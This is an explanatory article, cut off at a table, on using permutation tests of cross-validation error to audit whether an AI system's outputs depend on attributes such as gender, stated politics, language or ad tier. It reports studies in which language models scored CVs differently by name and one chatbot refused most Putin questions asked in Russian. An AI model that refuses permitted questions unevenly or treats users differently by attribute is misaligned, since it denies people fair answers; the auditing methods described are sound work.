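# Permutation tests on cross-validation error as an audit of whether an AI system's behaviour depends on an attribute

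## What does it mean for a model's output to depend on an attribute?

A permutation test is a statistical method for judging whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would produce. The analyst shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes the difference after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. A similar question arises with AI systems that score job applicants or answer political questions. People outside the companies that run these systems want to know whether the outputs depend on who is asking or whom the query describes. An audit is a study that looks for such dependence by sending the system queries and recording its outputs.

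Guo, Lee and Toulis (2025), in *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments*, built a version of the test for online businesses that show two website designs to randomly chosen customers. They train two machine-learning models to predict each customer's behaviour, include the design the customer saw as an input to only one of them, and check whether that model predicts better. The calculation isn't specific to websites, but whether it can serve as an audit of an AI system is debatable, since no published audit appears to use this statistic.

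Suppose a deployed system reads a CV and returns a score from 1 to 10. The auditor can query it as any client could, but can't see its internals. The applicant's gender is the attribute, A, the score is the output, Y, and the rest of the CV makes up the other inputs, X. About one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring, according to a Society for Human Resource Management figure cited in the introduction to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

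Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this audit in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They gave 60 Japanese-format CVs to five large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots), showing each CV under twelve men's and twelve women's first names. CVs with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average, and nearly all of that advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the name. The effect was clear in four of the models individually, but not in Llama 3.3 70B (p = 0.085). By contrast, the literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

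### Three questions that sound alike

"Does the score depend on gender?" can mean at least three things:

1. Would this CV get a different score if the name at the top changed from a man's to a woman's and nothing else did?
2. Do women and men get different scores in the system's logs?
3. Does the system make more mistakes about women than about men?

Comparing average scores and swapping names can give different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the scorer doesn't use the name, and gives 8 to anyone with ten years' experience and 5 to everyone else. In the logs, 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have ten years' experience. Men then average 6.8 and women 5.9, although swapping the name on any CV would change nothing. If the vendor then adds 0.9 points to every woman's score, the averages match, but every score now depends on the name.

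A scorer that ignores names can still make more mistakes about women than about men. In the earlier example, imagine that an 8 earns a place on the shortlist, and that 50 of the men and 50 of the women would do the job well. If 45 of those men have the ten years' experience needed for an 8 but only 25 of those women do (perhaps because of career breaks), the system passes over a tenth of the good men and half of the good women.

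Whether changing the name changes the output is a causal question, and social scientists have a standard design for such questions, called the correspondence study. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that matched except for the name, and White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. In their textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat such studies as tests of "blindness", meaning whether the decision maker directly uses the sensitive attribute. They caution that a researcher can only signal race or gender, and that a name may also suggest social class or simply be unfamiliar. The same caution applies to audits of AI systems. In the chapter *Classification*, they explain that many features, each only faintly related to gender, can together predict it well. An auditor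 who changes the name but leaves the hobbies and the women's college in place has therefore tested only one of the ways gender can affect the output.

Whether scores in the logs differ by gender is a question about association. If scores and gender have no association, the system satisfies what the fairness literature calls independence or demographic parity; for a yes-or-no decision, this means equal acceptance rates in every group. American employment guidelines also compare these rates, and under their four-fifths rule a selection procedure becomes suspect when one group's rate falls below 80 percent of another's. The standard warning against inferring causes from such rates comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate largely because they applied to departments that rejected most applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley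 Admissions data* (2025) says that demographic parity "falls prey to Simpson's paradox" there, meaning that a pattern in the pooled figures can vanish or reverse inside the subgroups.

To compare mistakes, the auditor also needs to know the right answers, which for a CV scorer means knowing who would have done the job well. The usual criterion is equalized odds, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines as equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

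Practitioners sometimes report all three kinds of measure together. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ran a CV-ranking pipeline on 100 synthetic candidates and added cues such as gender, age or disability to each. Average score shifts and error-rate gaps stayed within tolerance for every cue, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking was borderline. An audit's result can therefore depend on which measure the auditor chooses, even among name-swap measures.

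When the auditor sets the attribute at random, the test by Guo and colleagues checks for a causal effect, meaning that changing the attribute changes the output. On logs, where the attribute was not randomised, the same calculation detects association. Guo and colleagues designed the test to detect any kind of effect and left measuring its size to other methods.

### Attributes that no law protects

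United States law recognises protected categories such as race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. An auditor may have good reason to examine a variable outside these categories, and the same statistics apply to any variable whose value the auditor can set.

A user's stated politics is one such attribute. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems and randomly assigned the political identity that the user revealed in small talk. On abortion, GPT took a position with every user, matching the user's own, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and answered almost nobody else. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's explicitly stated ideology was the largest biographical predictor of every analysed model's answers.

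Language is another attribute that an output can depend on. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 percent of those asked in English. Chatbots can also treat the language of a question as a clue to the user's country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that someone who asks about tax or labour law in a language that does not match where they live may get the wrong country's rules. In an audit of language, whether the system refused is a better output to test than the words of the reply, which will change with the language anyway.

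The attribute can also be the type of account. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in February that some American users on the two cheapest tiers, Free and Go, had begun to see advertisements. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", which is a testable claim of no effect. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would test it poorly, because the tiers may differ in other ways. But free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor with a batch of free accounts could randomly choose which ones opt out.

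### A permutation test by hand

OpenAI's sentence is close to what statisticians call a sharp null. A null hypothesis is the claim that a test is meant to refute, and the sharp null is the claim that the attribute has no effect on any output. In the notation of *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2025), each unit $i$ has two potential outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ without it. The experimenter sees only one of them. For CV $i$, the two outcomes are its score under a woman's name and its score under a man's. The sharp null holds that $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0)$ for every $i$. When a system's outputs vary from run to run, the sharp null has to be about probabilities. It then holds that, given the other inputs, the joint distribution of all the outputs is the same whatever names the auditor puts on the CVs.

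The sharp null is a stronger claim than the weak null, which only requires equality on average. A system could add a point for women who apply to be nurses and take one off for women who apply to be finance managers. If these changes cancelled out on average, the weak null would be true, but the sharp null would be false because individual scores would still depend on gender.

An auditor can't replace a statistical test by sending the same CV under two names and comparing the outputs, because two identical calls can also disagree. In *Framing the Narrative*, Qwen 3.6 27B had a 17 percent contradiction rate between runs on one set of multiple-choice items.

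Suppose the auditor has eight CVs, puts a woman's name on four chosen at random and a man's name on the other four, and calls the model once for each CV. The CVs with women's names score 9, 8, 7 and 6, and those with men's names score 6, 5, 4 and 3. The averages are 7.5 and 4.5. This gap suggests that the model's scores depend on the name, but the better CVs may have been given women's names by chance.

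If the sharp null is true, the names did nothing, and the eight scores would have been 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 however the draw had come out. Only the labels were left to chance. There are 70 ways to choose four CVs out of eight, all equally likely, and for each of them the auditor can add up the four scores that would have carried a woman's name:

| Sum of the four scores | Number of labellings |
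|---|---|
| 30 | 2 |
| 29 | 2 |
| 28 | 4 |
| 27 | 6 |
| 26 | 8 |
| 25 | 8 |
| 24 | 10 |
| 18 to 23 | 30 |

The real sum is 30. Two labellings reach it, because there are two scores of 6 and either can join the 9, the 8 and the 7. The p-value is the share of labellings whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, here 2/70, or about 0.029. In symbols, with $M$ possible labellings, $T$ for the real statistic and $T_g$ for its value under labelling $g$,

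$$p = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{g : T_g \ge T\}.$$

This one-sided p-value counts only labellings that favour women. An auditor who had no direction in mind beforehand should also count the two labellings at the other extreme, with a sum of 18, which gives 4/70, or 0.057.

By convention, many researchers reject the null when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The false positive rate of a test is how often it rejects the null when the null is true. (This is different from a classifier's false positive rate, which is used in equalized odds.) With these eight scores, a one-sided test at the 5 percent threshold rejects only when the sum is 30, because a sum of 29 would give a p-value of 4/70, or 5.7 percent. The test's false positive rate is therefore 2.9 percent, and calculating it doesn't require assuming a normal distribution or a large sample.

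The reasoning goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher and his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*. As Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, retell it, a colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. A taster with no such ability has one chance in 70 of sorting them perfectly. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, work out the weaker result as well: she gets at least three of the four milk-first cups right with probability 17/70, about 24 percent, so a single slip would have left Fisher with very little. They also point out that the 1/70 holds even if the lady favours certain patterns in her guesses, because the randomness comes from the experimenter. An auditor benefits from this in the same way. The system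 may be as quirky as it likes about CVs, so long as the names went on by lot. (The credit to Fisher has its doubters. Onghena has argued that he did not really adopt the randomization model in the passage that others cite.)

This kind of test is called a randomization test. It compares a statistic with its values under labels re-drawn by the same random rule that assigned them. When re-drawing means shuffling, as with the tea and the CVs, it is also a permutation test, and many writers use the two names interchangeably. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, object to this because a computer can also shuffle labels that nobody randomised. Their example is a trial in a Melbourne hospital that withdrew weekend allied health services from six wards, one per month, in random order. Re-drawing that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the raw difference in patients' length of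 stay. Shuffling the patients' months of admission, or their wards, gave p-values that round to zero, but treating these as stronger evidence requires assuming that patients from different months or wards are interchangeable. That is doubtful because some illnesses are seasonal and the wards have different specialities.

This assumption, called exchangeability, is that reshuffling the labels in the permitted ways leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. For the eight CVs, the random draw guarantees exchangeability if the sharp null is true. If the auditor had instead sent all the CVs with women's names in the morning and all those with men's names in the afternoon, a model update at noon could have produced the same gap, and shuffling the labels could not have distinguished the effect of the update from the effect of the names.

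The auditor doesn't have to use a sum of scores, which would miss the system that favours women as nurses and marks them down as finance managers. Guo and colleagues used prediction error to catch effects of that kind. They measure it by k-fold cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into k parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one of them, predicts the outputs in the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once. Holding out a fold matters because a flexible model can memorise its training data and look more accurate than it is.

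We can split the eight scores into four folds, {9, 3}, {8, 4}, {7, 5} and {6, 6}, and use a simple model that always predicts the average of its training data. With 9 and 3 held out, the other six scores average 6, so the model is off by 3 on both and each squared error is 9. The squared errors for the remaining folds are 4 and 4, 1 and 1, and 0 and 0. The mean of the eight squared errors is 3.5, which is the cross-validation error of a model without access to the names. The test statistic is the amount by which that error falls when a second model also has access to the names.

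## How does the cross-validation error test work, and why is it valid in small samples?

The second model uses the names. It predicts the average score of the training CVs whose names match the held-out CV's in gender. When the CVs that scored 9 and 3 are held out, the training CVs with women's names score 8, 7 and 6, and those with men's names score 6, 5 and 4. The model predicts 7 for the 9 and 5 for the 3, so it misses both by 2. Its mean squared error over all eight CVs is 2.22, compared with 3.5 for the model without the names, so the error difference is 1.28.

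To judge whether 1.28 is large, the auditor repeats the calculation for all 70 labellings, keeping the same four folds. Four labellings give 1.28 and none gives more, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. These are the same four labellings that the two-sided version of the earlier test counted, with sums of 30 and 18. Using the names reduces the error equally whether the women's names go with the high scores or the low ones, so the error difference doesn't show which group scored higher. In 60 of the 70 labellings, using the names makes the predictions worse, because each average is based on less data and the names give too little information about the scores to make up for this.

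### The procedure in an A/B experiment

Few experiments are small enough for the analyst to try every labelling. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 customers out of 100, so the analyst has to use a random sample.

Suppose an online shop runs the kind of website experiment that Guo and colleagues designed the test for, with $n$ customers. $Z_i$ is 1 if customer $i$ saw the new design and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is what the customer then spent, and $X_i$ is what the shop already knew about the customer. The shop chose the whole list $Z = (Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ by a known random rule, the assignment design, written $P_n$. Model $M_0$ predicts $Y$ from $X$. Model $M_1$ predicts $Y$ from $X$ and $Z$. Either can be a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a neural network. The statistic is

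$$T = \mathrm{CV}(M_0) - \mathrm{CV}(M_1),$$

where CV is the k-fold cross-validation error, measured in squared units. Procedure 1 of the paper then has three steps:

1. Compute $T$ from the real data.
2. Draw $R$ new treatment lists from $P_n$. For each new list $Z^{(r)}$, put it in the place of $Z$, leave $Y$ and $X$ as they are, and compute the statistic again. Call the result $t^{(r)}$.
3. Compute the p-value

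$$p = \frac{1}{R+1}\Big[\#\{r : t^{(r)} > T\} + U\,(1+m)\Big],$$

where $m$ is the number of re-drawn values that exactly equal $T$, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Say the shop draws $R = 199$ new lists, four of them give a larger statistic than the real one, and there are no ties. The p-value is then $(4 + U)/200$, which lies between 0.020 and 0.025 depending on $U$.

The formula has $R+1$ in the denominator because the real list counts as one of the 200. Leaving it out makes the p-value too small by about one divided by the number of permutations, and Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), found this error in most published permutation p-values. The error allows a p-value of exactly zero. If an analyst runs 1,000 tests of treatments that do nothing, with 199 draws each, the real statistic will be more extreme than every re-drawn one in about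 five of them. If the analyst reports these as zero, no correction for multiple testing can remove them.

The random number $U$ breaks ties, and without ties it seldom affects the result. For example, with 199 draws, no ties and a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects if at most nine re-drawn values exceed $T$, whatever the value of $U$. Because $U$ is random, two analysts could get slightly different p-values from the same draws. An analyst who wants to avoid this can set $U$ to 1, and the test remains valid. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, defend the random version because the permutations are already drawn at random.

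Ties can make a simplified version of the p-value formula give the wrong answer. The lecture slides *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Causal Inference in Experimental Studies* (Toulis, 2025) write 1 in place of $U(1+m)$, and Guo and colleagues do the same in a conference talk. This works when no two values are equal. But suppose $M_0$ and $M_1$ are lasso regressions, which set weak coefficients to exactly zero. If the lasso drops the treatment in every fold, for the real list and for all the others, then $M_1$ is identical to $M_0$ and all 200 statistics are zero. None exceeds the real one, so the simplified formula gives 1/200, or 0.005, for a model that ignored the treatment. The formula in the paper gives $U$, and with $U$ set to 1 the p-value is 1. Counting re-drawn values that are at least as large as $T$, not only the larger ones, corrects the simplified formula.

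The new lists must come from the rule the shop used, so the analyst tosses coins again if the shop tossed one for each customer, or shuffles the original assignments if it gave the new design to exactly half of them. Toulis applied the procedure to the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran from 1971 to 1986 and assigned more than 5,800 people in six American cities to plans ranging from free care to high copayments. The test rejected the hypothesis that the plan made no difference to spending, with a p-value close to zero. The experimenters had randomised plans by family, so a re-draw that follows their rule must move whole families from plan to plan.

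### Why the p-value is valid

Theorem 1 of the paper is that if the treatment has no effect, then $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ for every threshold $\alpha$, sample size and choice of models. Guo and colleagues prove it in a few lines, mostly by citing a textbook. The proof below is more detailed and uses $R = 199$.

1. Hold the customers' spending $Y$ and their characteristics $X$ at the values that the shop observed. If the sharp null is true, spending contains no information about who saw which design. Given $Y$ and $X$, the real list $Z$ is therefore still just a random draw from $P_n$.
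2. The analyst draws the other 199 lists from $P_n$ too. All 200 lists are now independent draws from one distribution, and someone who received them in a shuffled pile, along with $Y$ and $X$, could not tell which one the shop had used.
3. The analyst turns each list into a number by the same recipe: train the models, measure the errors, subtract. The 200 numbers are then also independent draws from one distribution.
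4. The real number $T$ is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 200. If there are no ties, the chance that exactly $j$ numbers exceed it is 1/200 for each $j$ from 0 to 199. The p-value is $(j + U)/200$, and $U$ spreads it evenly over the gap between $j/200$ and $(j+1)/200$. So $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that it is at most 0.05 is 5 percent.
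5. With ties, suppose that a block of $1 + m$ numbers share one value and $a$ numbers lie above the block. The chance that $T$ belongs to the block is $(1+m)/200$. If it does, $p$ falls evenly between $a/200$ and $(a + 1 + m)/200$, an interval of exactly that width. The p-value is still uniform.
6. This holds for whatever $Y$ and $X$ the shop observed, so it also holds on average over all of them.

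This argument doesn't need most of the usual conditions of a statistical test. The models don't have to predict well. If $M_1$ is useless, it is equally useless for all 200 lists, and the only drawback is that the test will miss real effects (a later section covers power). The sample size $n$ doesn't have to be large, because none of the six steps is an approximation. The two groups don't have to be alike either. Guo and colleagues point out that the false positive rate holds even when, by chance, the customers who saw the new design differ greatly from the rest.

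The test doesn't require independent outcomes. Guo and colleagues include independent noise in their outcome model and use it to analyse power, but the six steps don't need it. If a snowstorm halves everyone's spending on the same day, or if neighbours tend to buy the same things, the outcomes in $Y$ will be correlated. The test is still valid because step 1 holds all of $Y$ fixed and relies only on the draw that produced $Z$. However, the sharp null must be about the outcomes jointly. Toulis writes the null hypothesis as $Y_i(1) \overset{d}{=} Y_i(0)$, meaning that each customer's spending has the same distribution under both designs, and calls this slightly weaker than Fisher's sharp null. When outcomes are dependent, equality for each customer separately isn't enough for step 1, because the treatment could change how customers' outcomes depend on each other. One customer's treatment could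 also affect another customer's outcome, which a later section discusses.

Step 2 fails if the analyst picks the comparison lists by hand. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives a small example with the data 1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8. The analyst compares this ordering with two others. One swaps the first value with the third and the second with the fourth, and the other swaps the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Anyone who knows these two rearrangements can work out which of the three orderings was the real one, because starting from either of the others would have produced an ordering that isn't in the set. So the real data aren't equally likely to be any of the three, and the p-value is invalid.

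Researchers have made this mistake with "balanced" permutations, where each new group takes exactly half its members from each old group so that every shuffle mixes the real groups thoroughly. The real labelling isn't balanced with respect to itself, so it stands out from the set for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Hemerik and Goeman warn that such tests can reject far too often. They prove that the test is valid when the permitted shuffles form a mathematical group, meaning that the set includes leaving everything in place, every shuffle has an inverse in the set, and doing any two in succession gives another shuffle in the set. All possible shuffles of the labels form such a group, and so do all shuffles within fixed blocks of customers. A random sample from the group also works, provided that the real labelling is counted as part of the sample.

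### Refitting the model on every draw

Step 3 includes training $M_1$, so the analyst has to train it again on every re-drawn list. It isn't enough to train $M_1$ only on the real list and then give it the re-drawn labels when it makes its predictions. With 199 draws and ten folds, the test takes 2,000 fits, including the ten on the real list.

Suppose an auditor takes this shortcut with the eight CVs, training one model per fold on the real names and then scoring all 70 labellings with those models. The models have learned that CVs with women's names score higher, so they predict well only for labellings with that same pattern. Only one other labelling now does as well as the real one, so the p-value, which counts both, falls from 4/70 to 2/70, or 0.029. It is smaller because the test is invalid, not because the test is more sensitive. If the names had no effect, each of the 70 labellings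 would have been equally likely to be the real one, and the shortcut gives 2/70 for four of them. A p-value of 0.029 would therefore turn up 5.7 percent of the time, twice as often as it should.

Here the damage is limited because the auditor still scores each CV with a model that wasn't trained on it. Without held-out folds, a flexible model that has memorised its training data, including the labels, would fit the real list almost perfectly and every other list less well, so the test could reject nearly every time.

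Zheng and Zhang (2026) state in *Fit CATE Once* that, in general, any model inside the statistic must be independent of the real assignments, given the covariates and the outcomes. If the analyst fitted the model to those assignments, the real and re-drawn statistics no longer have the same distribution. Refitting the model for every draw fixes this, but they consider it too much computation in most cases. The usual alternative is sample splitting, where the analyst fits the model to one part of the data and tests on the rest, but this reduces power. Their own solution works for experiments that follow the same units over time. A treatment that starts at random times adds spread to the outcomes, and the amount of spread shows how strongly each kind of unit responds, though not whether the response is positive or negative. The analyst can therefore learn most of the model without looking at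 the assignments.

The same principle determines most choices about how to run the cross-validation. The analyst must treat every re-drawn list the same way as the real one.

The easiest mistake to make is in choosing the folds. It is good practice in machine learning to balance them, so that each has the same share of treated units. But if the analyst balances the folds on the real list and keeps them for the re-drawn lists, only the real list is sure to be balanced. Balance can change the error even when the average score doesn't depend on the labels. For example, some of the 70 labellings of the eight CVs give both groups an average score of exactly 6. For these, the error of $M_1$ is 6.22 if every fold has one name of each gender, but 3.5 if every fold has two names of the same gender. Balancing would have put the real labels at a disadvantage in this case, and some other rule might favour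 them.

The analyst can safely choose the folds without looking at the labels and keep them throughout, or rebuild them by the same rule for every list of labels. The folds for the eight CVs meet the first condition because they paired the highest score with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, without regard to names. Guo and colleagues treat the folds as fixed in their proofs and note that random folds also work if one conditions on the split that was drawn. *Cross-modal decoding of emotional expressions in fMRI*, a brain-imaging study, shuffled the labels 100 times for each participant and kept the original folds each time.

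Random forests and neural networks also depend on a random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. The analyst can use the same seed for every list or a fresh seed for each, including the real list. But the test is invalid if the analyst runs the real list under ten seeds, keeps the best result, and compares it with re-drawn lists that were each run under one seed. In the extreme case where the statistic is only seed noise, the best of ten runs would land in the top 5 percent with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent.

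The settings of a model, such as the smallest size at which a tree may stop splitting, raise the same issue. Guo and colleagues try several settings for their random forests and use the lowest cross-validation error in the statistic. This does no harm here because they repeat the search for every re-drawn list. The lowest of several errors is an optimistic estimate of how well the model will predict new data, but the optimism is the same for all the lists. It would do harm if the analyst searched only on the real list and then used the winning settings for every re-drawn list. Someone who can't repeat the search can choose the settings from $Y$ and $X$ alone, for instance by tuning $M_0$, or take them from an earlier experiment.

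### What the model without the treatment is for

With folds and seeds fixed, $M_0$ gives the same result every time. It never sees the treatment, so re-drawing the treatment can't change it. The eight CVs gave it an error of 3.5 under all 70 labellings. Guo and colleagues mention this in passing, in their proof about power, but it has a consequence for the p-value too. Write $\mathrm{CV}_1$ for the error of $M_1$ on the real list and $\mathrm{CV}_1^{(r)}$ for its error on a re-drawn one. Since $\mathrm{CV}(M_0)$ is the same on both sides, it cancels:

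$$t^{(r)} > T \iff \mathrm{CV}_1^{(r)} < \mathrm{CV}_1.$$

The p-value depends only on how well $M_1$ predicts. An analyst could leave out $M_0$, count how often a re-drawn list gives a lower error than the real one, and get exactly the same p-value.

So a poor $M_0$ can't cause a false positive. Suppose the analyst uses a linear regression for $M_0$ and a random forest for $M_1$, and spending depends nonlinearly on customers' ages. The forest will predict much better, so the error difference will be large and positive even if the new design has no effect on spending. But the difference will be just as large for the re-drawn lists, so the p-value won't be unusually small.

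The result can be significant even when $M_1$ predicts worse than $M_0$. A useless extra input tends to make predictions slightly worse, so the error difference is often below zero under the null hypothesis. If the re-drawn values cluster around −0.4 and the real one is −0.05, the result may well be significant. The error difference therefore has to be compared with the re-drawn values rather than with zero.

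$M_0$ does provide a sense of scale. An error of 2.22 is hard to interpret alone, but the error without the names was 3.5, so including them reduces it by 37 percent. For this comparison, the two models should be of the same type, with the same settings to choose from, so that the treatment is the only difference between them. A later section discusses how far the reduction can serve as a measure of the effect.

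### Why not use a t-test on the folds?

A paired t-test would take less computation than re-drawing and refitting. Ten-fold cross-validation already produces ten error differences, one per fold, and the t-test would check whether their average is far from zero.

The t-test assumes ten independent observations, which ten-fold cross-validation does not provide. Any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each fold is test data in one round and training data in the other nine. If a few unusual customers happen to make $M_1$ look good, they do so in many folds at once.

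Suppose that the $K$ fold differences each have variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big).$$

The t-test estimates it from the spread of the differences around their average, and correlated values lie closer together than independent ones. What it gets, on average, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,(1-\rho).$$

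With $K = 10$ and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is $0.19\,\sigma^2$ and the estimate is $0.09\,\sigma^2$, less than half. If the differences are normally distributed, a two-sided test at the 5 percent threshold rejects a true null hypothesis about 15 percent of the time.

This is hard to fix because the ten differences give only an average and a spread, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, the true variance and the correlation. A small spread could mean a small variance, or a large variance with a high correlation, and we can't tell which from a single round of cross-validation.

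In a May 2026 preprint, *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues measured how common and how serious the problem is. They searched leading journals (impact factor of at least 15) for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that compared models by cross-validation. Of the 210 studies where they could tell how the test used the results from the folds, 204 (97 percent) treated the folds as independent. The proportion was no lower in recent years, in journals with stricter policies, or in studies that shared their data or code. Zeng and colleagues admit they made the same mistake in their own earlier work.

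To measure the false positive rate, researchers made two copies of a dataset and shuffled the correct answers for the same percentage of cases in each, but for a different set of cases. Models trained on the two copies are different but equally good on average, so a test should declare one of them better only 5 percent of the time. Across 420 scenarios, with data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic pathways, the paired t-test on one round of ten-fold cross-validation declared one model better about 19 percent of the time. When the cross-validation was repeated 30 times with new folds, as many guides recommend for stability, the rate rose to 77 percent. It approaches 100 percent as the repetitions increase, because the t-test counts each repetition as new data, so any accidental difference eventually becomes significant.

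These rates may not apply exactly to a comparison of $M_0$ with $M_1$. A useless treatment tends to make $M_1$ slightly worse, which would somewhat lower the rate of false claims in favour of $M_1$. We can't say by how much without knowing the correlation.

Permutation alone does not make a test valid. Zeng and colleagues also tried a paired permutation test on the fold results, and its false positive rate was too high as well. That test swaps the finished fold results between the two models as though the folds were independent. In Procedure 1, the analyst re-draws the treatment and reruns the whole cross-validation, so any correlation between the folds also affects every re-drawn statistic. For the same reason, repeating the cross-validation with new folds is harmless in Procedure 1, as long as every treatment list gets the same number of repetitions.

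Some tests allow for the correlation. The corrected resampled t-test assumes that the correlation equals the share of the data in each test fold, which is 0.1 for ten folds. In the main simulations of Zeng and colleagues, this was still too optimistic in 44 percent of scenarios. Their own test, SHARP, splits the data into two halves at random, cross-validates the models separately in each half, and repeats this with new splits. Because the two halves share no data, their results are independent, so the variance and the correlation can be estimated separately. SHARP controlled false positives in nearly all scenarios, though each model learns from only half the data. However, it tests which of two models predicts better on average, and it does not use the random assignment of treatment.

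A larger sample doesn't necessarily rescue the fold-based approach, as Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, show. Earlier work had established that confidence intervals from cross-validation become accurate in large samples if the quantity of interest is stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes it very little. Bayle and colleagues examined how little is little enough. In their notation, $\gamma$ measures how much a model's error, or the difference between two models' errors, shifts when one training example changes, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much it varies from one test case to the next. The theory requires that

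$$r = \frac{n\,\gamma}{\sigma^2}$$

shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For the error of a single lasso regression, it does. For the difference between two lasso regressions with slightly different settings, $\sigma^2$ itself shrinks, at least as fast as $1/n^2$, because the two models make ever more similar predictions. When at least one input is irrelevant, $\gamma$ shrinks no faster than $1/(n^2\sqrt{n})$. That is too slow to offset the factor $n$ as well, so $r$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. In simulations with up to 100,000 observations, the intervals for the difference remained too narrow.

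This is a problem when comparing $M_0$ with $M_1$. If the treatment has no effect, two good models will make nearly identical predictions, so the variance of the difference vanishes exactly when the test needs to be reliable. Whether $\gamma$ vanishes quickly enough to compensate depends on the type of model. Bayle and colleagues prove the failure only for the lasso and a close relative, and ridge regression did not fail in their simulations. Procedure 1 avoids the question because it uses no variance estimate. The re-drawn statistics show directly how much the error difference varies when the treatment has no effect.

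### Analysis of variance and variable importance

Fitting a model with and without the treatment is a much older idea than machine learning. In the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, the analyst fits two linear models to all of the data and compares their sums of squared residuals. For the eight CVs, the squared residuals sum to 28 around the overall average of 6, and to 10 around the separate group averages of 7.5 and 4.5. ANOVA turns the drop of 18 into an F-statistic of 10.8. If the scores are normally distributed around their group averages, with equal variance in both groups, the p-value is 0.017.

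That is much smaller than 0.057, and the difference comes from the normality assumption. Gerber and Green, whose textbook on field experiments Guo and colleagues cite, avoid this assumption by using a randomization test with an F-statistic. For the eight CVs, the F-statistic is largest for the same four labellings as before, so the p-value is again 4/70.

Procedure 1 generalises this approach by allowing nonlinear models and measuring their errors on held-out data. Held-out data are needed because adding an input to a least-squares model never increases the residual sum of squares on the data used to fit it, and almost always lowers it, even if the input is a column of random digits. With a model flexible enough to fit every point, the sums of squares with and without the extra input would both be zero, so their difference would be useless as a statistic.

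Toulis also connects the statistic to measures of variable importance, which data scientists use to rank the inputs of a model. In terms of the best possible predictions, the importance of the treatment is

$$E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X])^2\big] - E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X, Z])^2\big],$$

the amount by which the expected squared error falls when the predictor is allowed to know $Z$. The error difference estimates this quantity from a limited sample and with imperfect models.

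The best-known measure of this kind is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced along with random forests in 2001. Each tree in a forest learns from a random part of the data, so the cases left out can test it. To find the importance of an input, the analyst shuffles its values among those left-out cases and records how much worse the predictions become. Guo and colleagues note that, in an experiment that assigned the treatment completely at random, their statistic reduces to Breiman's if one replaces the cross-validation errors with the forest's errors on left-out cases under shuffled treatments.

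To compute permutation importance, the analyst trains the forest once, on the real values, and shuffles afterwards, so it isn't a permutation test despite its name. This is reasonable for ranking inputs, since the goal is to measure how much this particular forest relies on each one. But using those same shuffles to compute a p-value would be the shortcut that turned 4/70 into 2/70. To get a valid p-value, the analyst has to treat the importance score as the statistic $T$. This means repeatedly re-drawing the treatment, growing a new forest and computing its importance score, then counting how many of the new scores are at least as large as the real one.

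## How can an auditor run the test on a deployed system?

To turn the website experiment into an audit, the auditor replaces each of its parts. For a system that scores CVs, the replacements are:

| Website experiment | Audit of a CV scorer |
|---|---|
| Customer $i$ | Call $i$ to the system |
| Design shown, $Z_i$ | Gender of the name on the CV, $A_i$ |
| Spending, $Y_i$ | Score returned, $Y_i$ |
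| What the shop knew about the customer, $X_i$ | The rest of the CV, $X_i$ |
| The shop's random rule, $P_n$ | The auditor's random rule, $P_n$ |

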